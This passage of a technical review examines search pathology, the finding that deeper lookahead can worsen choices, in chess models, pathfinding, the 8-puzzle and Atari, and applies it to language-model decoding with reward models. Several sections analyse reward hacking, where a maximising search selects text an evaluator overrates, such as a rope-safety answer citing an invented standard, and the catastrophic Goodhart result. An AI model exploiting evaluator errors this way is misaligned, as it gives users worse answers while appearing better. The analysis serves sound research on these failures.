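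Suppose that positive values are wins and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator will mistake a position worth 0.2 for a loss 42% of the time, and a position worth 3 about once in 740. In an undecided game, values are near 0 at the root and just below it, but further down more positions are clearly won or lost. So although the noise is the same at every depth, the evaluator makes fewer win–loss mistakes at deeper leaves, and Luštrek reports that this is enough to offset the amplification Beal found. The summary presents this as an explanation that needs no dependence between neighbouring positions. But the explanation assumes that one move changes a value only a little, which is close to a kind of dependence.

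The same work explains how taking a maximum can reduce error. Suppose a player has two moves with true values 0 and 1, and the evaluator's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The correct backed-up value is 1. The higher of the two scores averages 1.20, which reflects maximisation bias, but the standard deviation of that higher score is only 0.87. When the better move's score is too low, the other score sometimes replaces it and makes the error smaller. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.80.

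The bias of 0.20 doesn't affect the choice if every option has it. If all pairs of moves in the tree differ by 1 in this way, comparing two moves by their own scores picks the wrong one 24% of the time, and looking one ply further reduces this to about 21%. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a similar finding by Aleksander Sadikov and others for chess endgames with a king and rook against a king. Deeper search could make the values less accurate but the choice of move more accurate, because the evaluator's bias was about the same at all the leaves and so didn't change their order. This supports Beal's suspicion that he had measured the wrong kind of accuracy.

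### Rival and compatible explanations

Nau attributed chess programs' escape from pathology to related positions, whereas Pearl attributed it to early endings. Each has a model in which his property is sufficient, and Luštrek's real-valued model avoids pathology without early endings, so none of the properties is necessary. They can also operate together, since a chess tree has related positions, lines that end early and graded scores. Abramson, too, saw no contradiction between Nau's conjecture and Pearl's.

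Deeper search helps only if an evaluator's errors fall with depth faster than minimax multiplies them. Nau's P-game results showed that an evaluator can get better near the end of the game and still not meet this condition. Traps and realistic errors are two ways to make errors fall fast enough.

Researchers also disagreed about whether pathology depends on the evaluator's granularity, the number of different scores it can give. Bratko and Gams, and also Pearl, found that adding scores did not prevent pathology. Anton Scheucher and Hermann Kaindl later found in simulations that it did. In Luštrek's account, the granularity needed depends on the branching factor b, the number of moves per position. Each level of minimax discards b − 1 of every b scores and tends to remove the highest and lowest. If the evaluator has few scores, only two are left after several levels and the moves often tie.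 This happens faster when b is larger, so the evaluator needs more distinct scores.

### Three factors in synthetic trees and real games

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the two sides of this research together. They simulated trees that varied in branching factor, granularity and the similarity of nearby positions, then looked for the same trends in real games. They measured pathology as the proportion of correct decisions at one depth divided by the proportion one ply deeper, so a value above 1 means that the extra ply led to fewer correct decisions. In the simulations, pathology was more likely and more severe with more moves per position, fewer distinct scores and less similarity. They considered some older explanations to be special cases of similarity. One is that the same position can often be reached by several routes. Another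 is that the evaluator is reliable on enough of the positions at a given level, which is close to Pearl's view of traps.

The results for real games, as Zuckerman and colleagues report them, were less reassuring than the record of chess engines:

| Game | Where deeper search did harm |
|---|---|
| Two chess endgames | 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, though deeper search helped overall |
| 8-puzzle (sliding eight numbered tiles into order) | 19.7% of positions |
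| Kalah (an African game of moving seeds between pits) | Throughout the game, if the branching factor was high enough |

Nau and colleagues modified kalah to make the experiments easier, so the last result may not apply to the game as people play it. The endgame figures are stronger evidence, because complete tables give the correct result for every position. They also show that deeper search can help overall and still do harm in some cases.

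Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game both players can win must have positions where deeper search leads to worse decisions. Their reason is the one behind Beal's result, that in a lost position a one-ply search is more likely to err than the evaluator alone. The error cannot hurt the player in that position, who is losing anyway, but it can lead a player one move earlier to enter it. Deeper search could likewise improve a decoder on average but make it worse on some prompts or at some points in a response.

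### The argument from finished text

Rashid and colleagues showed that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give meaningless scores to partial text. A search that runs to the end of the response avoids this problem because it scores complete responses, as the model was trained to do. This is the best argument for deep lookahead in decoding, and it resembles the argument from chess that positions at the end of a deeper search are easier to score correctly.

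Finishing the text introduces another source of error, because one ending may not be typical of the endings that could follow. Suppose a partial score is off by 2 points (all errors here are standard deviations), the reward model's error on finished text is 1 point, and the rewards of different endings vary by 2 points around their average. The score of one random ending then estimates that average with an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points, which is slightly worse than the partial score. The average of four endings is off by 1.1 points and the average of sixteen by 0.6. Sampling more endings can therefore correct for an unusual one, whereas scoring the same partial text again would give the same wrong score. This calculation assumes that the reward model's errors on different endings are independent. If the model overrates everything that follows from one opening, sampling more endings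 won't remove that error.

The argument also supports a narrower claim than "deeper is better". Looking three steps further ahead in a twenty-step solution usually still ends in partial text, so most of the benefit may come only when the lookahead reaches the end, much as P-game accuracy jumped at the last possible ply. Best-of-N also scores finished text, without building a tree. Finished text rarely has an exact score in Pearl's sense. A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with a known answer, but a reward model's score for complete advice about a climbing rope is still an estimate. A value function is trained on partial text, so it stands to gain less than a reward model from reaching the end.

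The 2010 study did not test the three factors from games on language models, so applying them to text is an inference. Branching factor counts against deep search, though a decoder that considers ten candidates has a branching factor of only ten, however large the model's vocabulary. Granularity mostly favours deep search, because reward models return real numbers, which seldom tie. However, a judge that grades from 1 to 5 has only five possible scores, and a pass/fail code test has two.

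The similarity between the values of neighbouring endings probably matters most. Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, varied the same three factors in trees with no opponent, where every level takes the maximum, as a maximising decoder does. The experiment used 10,000 random trees for each combination, with two to ten options per step and 2 to 300 distinct scores. Deeper search did harm at most settings when neighbouring values were unrelated, but when they were as similar as possible, the harm mostly disappeared and extra options made little difference.

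Responses that share a long prefix should often be similar in quality, since they share most of their content and any mistake already made, though a single "not" can reverse a piece of safety advice. Tavčar measures similarity as roughly the average spread among siblings divided by the spread across the whole tree, so a lower ratio means more similar siblings. For the eight complete responses on the rope tree, the ratio is 0.59 with the evaluator's scores. It falls to 0.25 if B2y, the answer with the invented safety standard, gets its true reward of 1 instead of 9. Siblings on that tree therefore have quite similar true rewards, and most of the apparent dissimilarity comes from the one false score that a maximising search would select.

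## Whether it matters that decoding has no opponent

In chess and P-games, an opponent makes every second choice. A decoder has no opponent, so if it backs up maximums, it does so at every level. Luštrek (2007), in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, treats the backup rule as the main difference between two-player search and single-agent search, which route planners and puzzle solvers use. He also notes that minimax pathology is known mostly from theoretical models, whereas single-agent pathology has turned up in practice. If the missing opponent explains this difference, the success of chess engines is weak evidence about decoding.

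### The same scores with and without an opponent

This example arranges four complete responses from the rope tree in two levels, so that each opening leads directly to two endings. B2y, the response with the invented safety standard, keeps its false score of 9 and its true reward of 1. In one version the decoder chooses both the opening and the ending, and in the other an opponent who wants a low score chooses the ending.

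| Opening | Scores of its endings | Backed-up score with an opponent | Backed-up score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 and 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Choice | | A | B |

An opponent would answer B with the ending worth 4, so the search would choose A even if B2y scored 900. Decoding has no opponent, so the search chooses B because of B2y's false score of 9.

The opponent protects against overrated endings but not against underrated ones. Suppose the evaluator scores B2y correctly at 1 but gives A2y 0 instead of 5. The search with an opponent now wrongly chooses B, by 1 to 0, while the decoder still chooses A, by 7 to 4. Minimax can go wrong by choosing overrated options at the levels where it maximises and underrated ones at the levels where it minimises. A maximising decoder goes wrong mainly by choosing something overrated, which is what reward hacking consists of.

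The difference grows with depth. In Beal's two-move model, an evaluator with a 1% error rate makes a lost position look won 2.3% of the time after four plies and 5% after eight. Without the opponent, a single wrong label anywhere below a hopeless opening makes it look good. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%, after four levels and 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%, after eight. At eight levels, almost every opening gets the top score, so the search has to choose among them at random.

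Tavčar's maximum-only trees saturated in a similar way, so he limited the top value's chance of reaching the root to 50%. Gams, Luštrek and Kaluža found in *Patologija končno razložena?* ("Pathology finally explained?") that one-player and two-player trees respond in much the same way to branching, granularity and similarity. But pathology appeared in the one-player model only after they set an extra parameter. They also warn that both models make pathology look more common than it is in practice.

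With finely graded scores, having an opponent matters much less. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, in *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* ("Why search deeper?"), used the same real-valued tree as in the previous section, with two options that differ by 1 at every fork. They compared levels that alternate between maximum and minimum, as with an opponent, with levels that all take the minimum, which is the best value when the values are costs. In both versions, the backed-up values became less variable at each of ten levels, so deeper search made better choices. A second extra level cut the error rate for the first choice from 21% to about 18%, with or without an opponent.

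The opponent does change the bias, because each maximum pushes scores up and each minimum pushes them down. After two levels of backup in this tree, the better option's score is about 0.34 too high without an opponent and only 0.06 too high with one. This bias does no harm because the options share it, but on the rope tree the bias falls entirely on one option.

### A pathological tree with four endings

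Research on single-agent search usually minimises a cost, such as the length of a route, and calls the evaluator a heuristic. An admissible, or optimistic, heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. With a consistent heuristic, the estimates for two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Researchers usually want both properties because they guarantee that complete search methods such as A* find the lowest-cost solution. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Vadim Bulitko and colleagues, 2003) showed that a search that stops early can get worse with depth even when its heuristic is admissible and consistent.

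In *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, Luštrek explains why looking further ahead leads to more mistakes in an example with two possible first moves, each with two continuations. The better move, J, has one continuation with a low cost and one with a much higher cost. The other move, K, has a slightly higher cost than J, and its two continuations have almost the same cost. The estimated cost of each state falls at random between its parent's estimate and its own true cost. Looking one move ahead picks K by mistake 46.1% of the time, and looking two moves ahead does so 48.6% of the time.

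The deeper search gives each first move the lower of two noisy estimates. Both of K's continuations have a good chance of producing a misleadingly low estimate, while J in effect has only one such chance, because its worse continuation rarely gets the lower estimate. When Luštrek made that continuation better, the two-move error fell to 42.6%. When he instead made one of K's continuations much worse, it fell to 39.1%. In decoding, an opening with several similar, mediocre endings could similarly beat an opening with one excellent ending and several poor ones, even if the search compared the same number of endings for each and no single score was far off.

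Bulitko later also observed pathology in the 8-puzzle, using a neural network as the heuristic. A learned heuristic like this is closer to a reward model than a hand-written distance formula is.

Depth helps in an equally small example from *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents. One action looks better at first but earns nothing, while the other leads to a reward M at the next step. An agent that picks the best-looking action misses M, however large it is, and so does a beam search that ranks sequences by their accumulated step scores. An agent that looks one step ahead finds it. Single-agent search can therefore gain as much from depth as game search can. But the proof assumes that lookahead uses the correct reward, so it has no evaluator errors to amplify.

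### Pathfinding on game maps

The largest single-agent experiments used maps from commercial computer games. In *Thinking Too Much* (2008), Luštrek and Bulitko generated 1,000 problems on five maps, each with a shortest route of 90 to 100 units from start to goal. Their agent used Learning Real-Time Search (Bulitko and Lee, 2006), which looks at every square within d moves. For each square on the edge of that area, it adds the distance to the square and the estimated distance from there to the goal. The agent walks to the square with the lowest total, then searches again.

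The initial estimate is the distance on a map without obstacles, so it never exceeds the true distance. If a search finds a higher value for the square where it began, the program raises the estimate for that square. Without these updates, the agent would often walk in circles behind a wall.

Luštrek and Bulitko solved each problem at depths 1 to 10. In 92.8% of problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth produced a longer path. They also measured the share of moves that didn't lie on a shortest path, and in 93.7% of problems that share rose with at least one increase in depth.

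These percentages overstate the harm, because a single small rise anywhere in the sequence counts as pathology. If depth made no difference and the results varied at random, almost every problem would have at least one such rise. To check whether the maps caused the pathology, Luštrek and Bulitko tested the first move from randomly chosen squares, using the same squares at every depth and no updates. Only 3.9% of individual squares were pathological. For sets of 485 squares, the average number that the agent visited per problem, 16.9% were pathological.

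They proposed four explanations for the difference and tested each one. The percentages below all use the share of wrong moves.

| Proposed cause | Test | Pathological problems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tends to visit squares where depth does harm | Use the squares it visited instead of random ones, without updates | 23.2%, up from 16.9% |
| Updates help shallow searches more than deep ones | Judge moves by the original estimates | 70.4%, down from 93.7% |
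| After a deep search, the agent makes many moves before searching again | Search after every move | 34.7%, down from 93.7% |
| Optimistic estimates mislead deep searches more | Use pessimistic estimates with errors of the same size | 86.1%, down from 93.7% |

Searching again after every move made the largest difference. An agent that searches to depth 10 and then walks ten squares does only about a tenth as much searching per move as one that searches to depth 10 before every move. It loses much of the advantage of depth, and small reversals between neighbouring depths become common. Searching after every move also made the paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1.

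The evidence on updates is less clear. Luštrek and Bulitko tried to treat all depths equally by updating every square inside the search area, but 93.3% of problems were still pathological. The effect of these updates also fell even more steeply with depth than before. This fits their claim that shallow searches benefit more from updates, though they concede that their original reasoning may not be entirely right.

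An earlier study by the same pair, *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, shows how much the counting rule matters. Its problems had distances from 1 to 100, and a rise in the error rate counted as pathology only if it was at least 9%. Pathology remained in 57.7% of problems when the agent followed its own plans but in 4.3% with random squares. The average path length was 175 at depth 1, between 225 and 227 at depths 2 to 5, and 187 at depth 10. No deeper search produced shorter paths on average than looking one move ahead, which is stronger evidence of harm than the percentages. Choosing the best depth separately for each problem would have cut the average to 108. Luštrek describes pathology in pathfinding as "common, but not very strong".

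### Optimistic and pessimistic heuristics

The explanation based on optimistic estimates is the most relevant to decoding. Suppose an agent has three routes, and the heuristic's estimates for them are off by 1, 2 and 5 units.

| Route | True cost | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| East | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| South | 12 | 7 | 17 |

The agent takes the route with the lowest estimate. If the estimates are optimistic, it goes south, which is the longest route and the one with the largest error. If they are pessimistic, it goes north, where the error is smallest. A deeper search compares more squares, from 8 at depth 1 to 80 at depth 10 on open ground. According to Luštrek and Bulitko, this gives the agent more chances to be misled by an optimistic heuristic and more chances to find an accurate estimate with a pessimistic one.

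Decoding reverses the sign, because a low cost corresponds to a high reward. An optimistic heuristic, which underestimates cost, is therefore equivalent to an evaluator that overrates text, and a pessimistic heuristic is equivalent to one that underrates it. If an evaluator never overrates anything, the response with the highest score is worth at least that score. Scoring more endings never lowers the highest score, so this guaranteed minimum never falls, but the true reward of the chosen response can. For example, if the evaluator gives 6 to a response worth 9 and the search then finds one that scores 7 and is worth 7, the true reward drops from 9 to 7.

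The pathfinding test of pessimism is weak evidence. Luštrek and Bulitko built their pessimistic heuristic by adding the original error to the true distance instead of subtracting it. The result equals twice the true distance minus the original estimate, so it contains information about walls that the original lacked. This may be why the paths became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. But the share of problems in which at least four of the nine increases in depth did harm rose from 26.8% to 50.8%. So an evaluator can give much better results at every depth and still become more pathological.

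The 8-puzzle allows a fairer comparison, because a program can calculate the true number of moves to the solution from all 181,440 solvable positions. Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko subtracted random noise from these numbers to make optimistic heuristics and added it to make pessimistic ones. The pessimistic heuristics did better. In *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams repeated the comparison using noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, which matches the error of a common 8-puzzle heuristic, and compared wrong moves at depths 1 and 5. Pessimistic heuristics again caused less pathology than optimistic ones, with both bell-shaped and uniform noise, and heuristics with errors in both directions fell in between. With two-sided errors, the deeper search made more mistakes only when the heuristic had fewer than ten possible values. Tavčar found the same order of the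 three kinds of heuristic in randomly generated mazes.

Luštrek's results on synthetic trees conflict with these findings. He generated 100,000 trees with two levels and two options per fork, and tried 100 sets of estimates on each. Consistency did most to prevent pathology. Optimism reduced pathology when the heuristic was consistent and its errors were normally distributed, but otherwise made little difference. The small size of the trees may explain the conflict, since the deeper search compared only four leaves and had few chances to find an extreme error. Consistency did not help in pathfinding, where updating every square in the search area kept the heuristic consistent. The 8-puzzle and maze results are a better guide to a decoder that compares dozens of candidates.

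Consistency would be hard to achieve in decoding anyway. In Luštrek's trees it means the estimated total cost never falls along a path, so the equivalent evaluator's score would never rise as the text gets longer. A value function that predicts the average final reward can't do this unless all continuations are equally good, because otherwise some are better than average and the score rises along them.

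### From maps to text

The two main causes of pathology in pathfinding are updating the evaluator and making many moves per search. The first doesn't carry over to decoding, because the evaluator normally stays fixed while a decoder writes a response. The second carries over only to decoders that keep a whole block of text after each search. Snell and colleagues' lookahead search discards its extra steps after scoring, so it resembles the agent that searches after every move.

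The closest figure for such a decoder is therefore 23.2%, not the figures above 90%, because it comes from squares that the agent reached, with a new search from each and no updates. It is still only a rough guide. An obstacle-free distance is wrong by a similar amount for neighbouring squares behind the same wall, while a reward model may overrate one particular phrase.

Two other differences make decoding riskier. Routes on a map rejoin, so an agent that takes a wrong turn can walk back and still reach the goal by a longer path. Partial texts form a tree, and an ordinary decoder that has kept a false sentence has to continue from it. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that errors build up in step-by-step generation. They found that a sampler that can backtrack avoids this, including when they trained the value function instead of constructing it by hand.

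Deeper search on a map also replaces part of the estimate with fact. Tracing a route across ten squares gives the exact distance across them and reveals any walls in the way. A decoder that generates ten more sentences has their exact text, but it still relies on the evaluator to estimate how good they are.

A search that keeps the best of many imperfect scores tends to select overrated options, even without a map or updates. Reward models usually overrate some text and underrate other text, so they fall between the optimistic and pessimistic heuristics of the 8-puzzle experiments. In those experiments, deeper search with two-sided errors still helped once the heuristic had at least ten possible values. But the errors were random and had the same spread almost everywhere. A decoder without an opponent lacks that protection when its evaluator greatly overrates a few kinds of text.

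## Which kinds of error make deeper search harmful

A maximising decoder tends to choose a response that the evaluator overrates, but that response may still be better than anything a shallower search would have found. Whether it is better depends less on the average size of the evaluator's errors than on which responses have large errors and whether similar responses share them.

### Equal, independent random errors

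Suppose the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), with the same standard deviation σ for every response. The chance that one error exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among n scores about n × e^(−t²/2) errors are that large. This number falls to 1 at t = √(2 ln n), so the largest error is typically about σ√(2 ln n). A tree with b options per step has n = b^d leaves at depth d, which makes the maximisation bias about σ√(2d ln b). It grows with the square root of the depth. With four options per step, the figures in units of σ are:

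| Depth | Leaves | Bias by the formula | Exact bias | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.88 | 2.34 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.72 | 3.25 | 2.30 |

The two bias columns assume that all the leaves are equally good, so the winner's lead is entirely error. The last column assumes that the leaves' true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation as the errors, and shows the winner's average true quality relative to an ordinary leaf. Half of the winner's lead is then real, so a deeper search overestimates its winner by more but also finds a better one.

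Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that if errors in the score are Gaussian and independent of true quality, a response's expected quality never falls as its score rises, whatever the distribution of true quality. Best-of-N therefore never gets worse, on average, as N grows. They also proved that best-of-N can decline only if, somewhere in the ranking, responses with higher scores are worse on average than those just below them.

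Their result applies to candidates that all come from the same source, such as complete responses sampled from the base model. The bias can do harm when a search compares openings it has explored unequally. Taking the maximum score adds an average of 2.34σ for an opening with 64 equally good endings, but only 1.03σ for one with four. The first opening would therefore win on average even if its endings were truly worse by σ.

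Errors can also make a search miss good choices without inflating its scores. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) tested search with a learned value function on drafting, the stage of a team video game in which the two sides pick their characters. Replacing the learned values with the true ones improved the search's results by 1.6 points on average and by up to 6 points in some simulated worlds. But in a test that redrew the game outcomes and retrained the value function, the search's predicted success was 0.6 points below its true success (uncertainty range −1.8 to +0.2). The opponent's picks may have cancelled the upward bias, which can't happen in decoding because there is no opponent.

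### One right answer in a growing pool

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* starts from the same Gaussian noise and concludes that too many candidates do harm. In its model, one candidate is right, and its true quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The right candidate has a single score, which is correct on average. The best of the wrong candidates gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

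n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The ratio Δ/σ is the evaluator's signal-to-noise ratio, and small improvements in it have a large effect. With four options per step, the formula allows these depths:

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Deepest full tree that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | None |
| 2 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 91 | 3 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 5 |

The assumption of exactly one right candidate matters a great deal here. It means that a pool of four is 25% right and a pool of 64 is less than 2% right, so the candidates get worse on average as the pool grows. Samples from a base model don't behave like this. If a quarter of its responses are right, a sample of 64 contains about 16 right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed pools with a fixed share of right answers. If right and wrong answers have equally variable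 scores and right answers score higher on average, accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows. At Δ/σ = 2, the two assumptions give:

| Candidates | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer chosen, if exactly one is right | 82% | 59% | 38% |
| Right answer chosen, if a quarter are right | 82% | 94% | 98% |

The evaluator and its errors are the same in both rows. Accuracy falls in the first row because every added answer is wrong. Even there, 38% is far better than the 1.6% expected from choosing one of the 64 at random. So search can still be much better than no search past the point given by the formula, where the best wrong answer tends to score as high as the right one. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* presents the single right candidate as the worst case and its limit as a cautious one.

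A tree can resemble this worst case if only one option is right at every step, as in a proof with a single workable route. Each extra level then multiplies the number of leaves by four, but only one leaf is right. At Δ/σ = 2, a search that looks one step ahead chooses the right first step 82% of the time. This falls to 68% when the search scores all 16 leaves at depth 2, and to 53% when it scores all 64 at depth 3. Three separate one-step choices would find the whole route 56% of the time, compared with 38% for one choice among the 64 leaves.

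These figures assume that the evaluator separates right from wrong equally well at every depth. If Δ/σ is 2 for partial text but 3 for finished text, choosing once among 64 finished responses finds the right one 73% of the time, which is better than making three separate choices. Reaching finished text can therefore help more than the larger pool hurts.

### Pass/fail scores

Suppose the evaluator only passes or fails a response, as a set of tests does with a program, and that it wrongly passes 5% of bad responses. Some openings cannot lead to a good response. Under maximum backup, a single false pass makes such an opening look as good as any other, and the chance of at least one false pass among n leaves is 1 − 0.95^n.

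| Leaves under each opening | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead opening contains a false pass | 18.5% | 56% | 96% |
| Correct first choice, one good opening and one dead | 91% | 72% | 52% |
| Correct first choice, one good opening and three dead | 75% | 43% | 26% |

The last two rows assume that the good opening always has a leaf that passes and that the program picks at random when openings tie. As the search gets deeper, the program's chance of picking the good opening approaches that of a random guess, which is 50% with two openings and 25% with four. The evaluator's error rate is 5% throughout.

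The backup rule causes part of the harm, because it records whether an opening has a passing leaf but not how many. Suppose there are four openings with 64 leaves each. Three are dead, and half of the fourth's leaves are good responses. If the program picks at random from all the passing leaves, as best-of-N would, it gets a good response about 74% of the time. If it uses the same test in a tree search, first picking an opening by maximum backup and then taking a passing leaf from it, it gets a good response about 25% of the time.

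Average backup would also work here, since about 52% of the good opening's leaves pass, compared with 5% of a dead opening's. It would help much less if only one of the good opening's 64 leaves were a good ending. The opening's pass rate would then be about 6.5%, which is hard to tell apart from 5% with so few leaves.

### Larger errors on unfamiliar text

A learned evaluator is usually less accurate on inputs unlike those in its training data. A search that tries many options finds more of these inputs, and it is more likely to select them because the evaluator's errors on them are larger.

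Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, measured this effect in Atari games. They added a search over every possible move to agents that already played better than people. The search used the game's own emulator, so its predictions of future positions and points were exact. Only the values at the leaves were estimates, taken from the agent's own value function. In many games the search lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play. The loss was largest at depth 1.

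In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, this shallow search chose the same move as the original agent in only 18% of positions. In Frostbite, which has 18 possible moves and where the harm was greatest, it did so in 1.96%. Hallak and colleagues illustrate the cause with a position in which the ball is falling and the paddle has to move left. The trained agent nearly always moves left there, so its value function was seldom trained on what follows a move to the right, and it overrates the result. Across 200 episodes, the Bellman error, a measure of the value function's internal inconsistency, was about 1.5 times higher in Breakout for moves the agent had rejected than for those it chose, and twice as high in Frostbite.

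Their model gives the errors a standard deviation of σₒ under the agent's preferred move and a larger one, σₑ, under all other moves. With A moves per position, the preferred move has A^(d−1) leaves and the others together have nearly A^d. Applying the formula for maximisation bias to both groups shows how much of an advantage the other moves get:

bias gap ≈ √(2 ln A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d−1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

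With four moves, σₒ = 1 and σₑ = 2, the gap is about 2.5 at depth 2, 3.3 at depth 4 and 5.0 at depth 10. An unfamiliar move could be worse by nearly that much and still look better on average. Hallak and colleagues propose to correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the gap.

Discounting reduces the problem in games. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so the gap at depth d is multiplied by γ^d. Hallak and colleagues use this to explain why deeper searches lost less than a search of depth 1. However, at γ = 0.99, the usual value for Atari agents, the discounted gap keeps growing until a depth of about 50, far deeper than an exhaustive search can reach. A more likely explanation is that a deeper search in a real game collects more exact points along the way. Hallak and colleagues' model assumes that these points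 don't help to identify the best move.

A second experiment by Hallak and colleagues supports their diagnosis that the value function was inaccurate on unfamiliar positions. They trained new agents using tree search throughout, so the value function learned from the positions the search led to. After two days of training on the same hardware, agents that searched to depth 4 scored higher than agents that searched to depth 1 in all five games. In Asteroids, the score rose from 2,093 at depth 1 to 17,929 at depth 4.

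Decoding usually lacks both of the protections found in games, which are discounting and exact rewards collected along the way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how each level of search multiplies the leaf error by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, 35% of the error remains after ten levels, but decoders seldom discount, and at γ = 1 all of it remains. A decoder also doesn't normally collect exact rewards as it writes.

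On the other hand, the Atari search tried every move, while a decoder usually considers only text that is likely under the base model. If the evaluator was trained on similar text, few candidates will be unlike its training data. A decoder also doesn't have to predict the state that follows each choice, as some game-playing programs do. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested one such program, MuZero, with different amounts of search. More search improved its play in Go and Gomoku, but in Pacman its results fell once it ran thousands of simulations per move, possibly because prediction errors had accumulated. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), which also searched through predicted states, generally got its best results at depth 2. Giving more weight to values from deeper states made the search more sensitive to errors in both the predictions and the values.

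Restricting the search to likely text doesn't remove the risk, because a large enough sample includes unlikely responses. Suppose the evaluator scores every response correctly except one in 10,000, a bad one worth 0 that it scores as 1. Its root-mean-square error on the base model's output is only 0.01. A sample of 100 responses has a 1% chance of containing the bad one, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can degrade past a critical N even when the evaluator is accurate on average over the base model's responses. They also proved that if the ideal response has probability 1/C under the base model and the evaluator's root-mean-square error is ε, there are cases in which any method using such an evaluator falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ε√C. For ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, that is 0.25 on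 a scale from 0 to 1.

Errors may also be larger on bad text in particular. Yano and colleagues found that right answers to mathematics and programming problems had higher average scores but that wrong answers often had more variable ones. In their Gaussian model, the more variable group wins once the pool is large enough. The best wrong answer catches up at about

n = e^(Δ²/2s²)

where Δ is now the difference in average score and s the difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 2 points higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates, between depths 5 and 6 with four options per step. If it is 2, the crossover comes at about seven candidates. Beyond that point accuracy falls towards zero, although the share of right answers in the pool stays the same. This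 is a stronger result than the one from the single-right-answer model, because the evaluator's errors alone cause the decline.

Gui and colleagues found the same effect when quality varied continuously. When the evaluator's errors were largest on the worst responses, best-of-N could do worse than choosing at random. In one such case, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so high pairwise accuracy doesn't rule out this failure.

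They also showed that an unfamiliar input format can change how a real reward model responds to more candidates. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy with the Tulu-3 8B reward model peaked at 64 candidates when the model was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. In another test, they hid the question but kept the usual chat format, and found no clear decline. The change of format may therefore have caused much of the earlier decline.

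### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution has a heavy tail if very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. A high score can come from high quality or from a large error, and the shape of the tail determines which is more likely. Suppose half of all responses are good (worth 1), the other half are bad (worth 0), and the errors are independent of quality. The probability that a response with a given score is good is then:

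| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tail), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a response scoring 10 is almost certainly good. With heavy-tailed errors, errors of 99 and 100 are about equally common, so a score of 100 contains almost no information about quality.

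*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an independent error, and selects responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward of the selected responses back to that of the base model. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

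A second result concerns training that penalises KL divergence, which measures drift from the base model. With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no drift. It does this by producing a response with an enormous score on rare occasions and otherwise behaving like the base model. The average true reward then barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it means that limiting KL divergence does not necessarily prevent reward hacking.

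Best-of-N can't exploit rare scores to this extent, because it has to find them by sampling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad family of rewards, including some with heavy tails, the proxy reward of best-of-N grows no faster than a power of ln N, and concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for this family. But this bound applies only to the proxy reward. True quality can still return to the base model's average, and Gui and colleagues proved that it does as N grows when errors are heavy-tailed. So if a moderate N improves on random choice, there is a best N, and going past it lowers true quality.

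The N at which quality starts to fall may be too large for an experiment to reach. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with Student's t errors, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality always peaked and then fell. With 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Best-of-N mostly depends on responses in about the top 1/N of the reward ranking. For a full tree with four options per step, this is the top 1.6% at depth 3 and the top 0.1% at depth 5, so each extra level relies on a part of the ranking that shallower searches have hardly tested.

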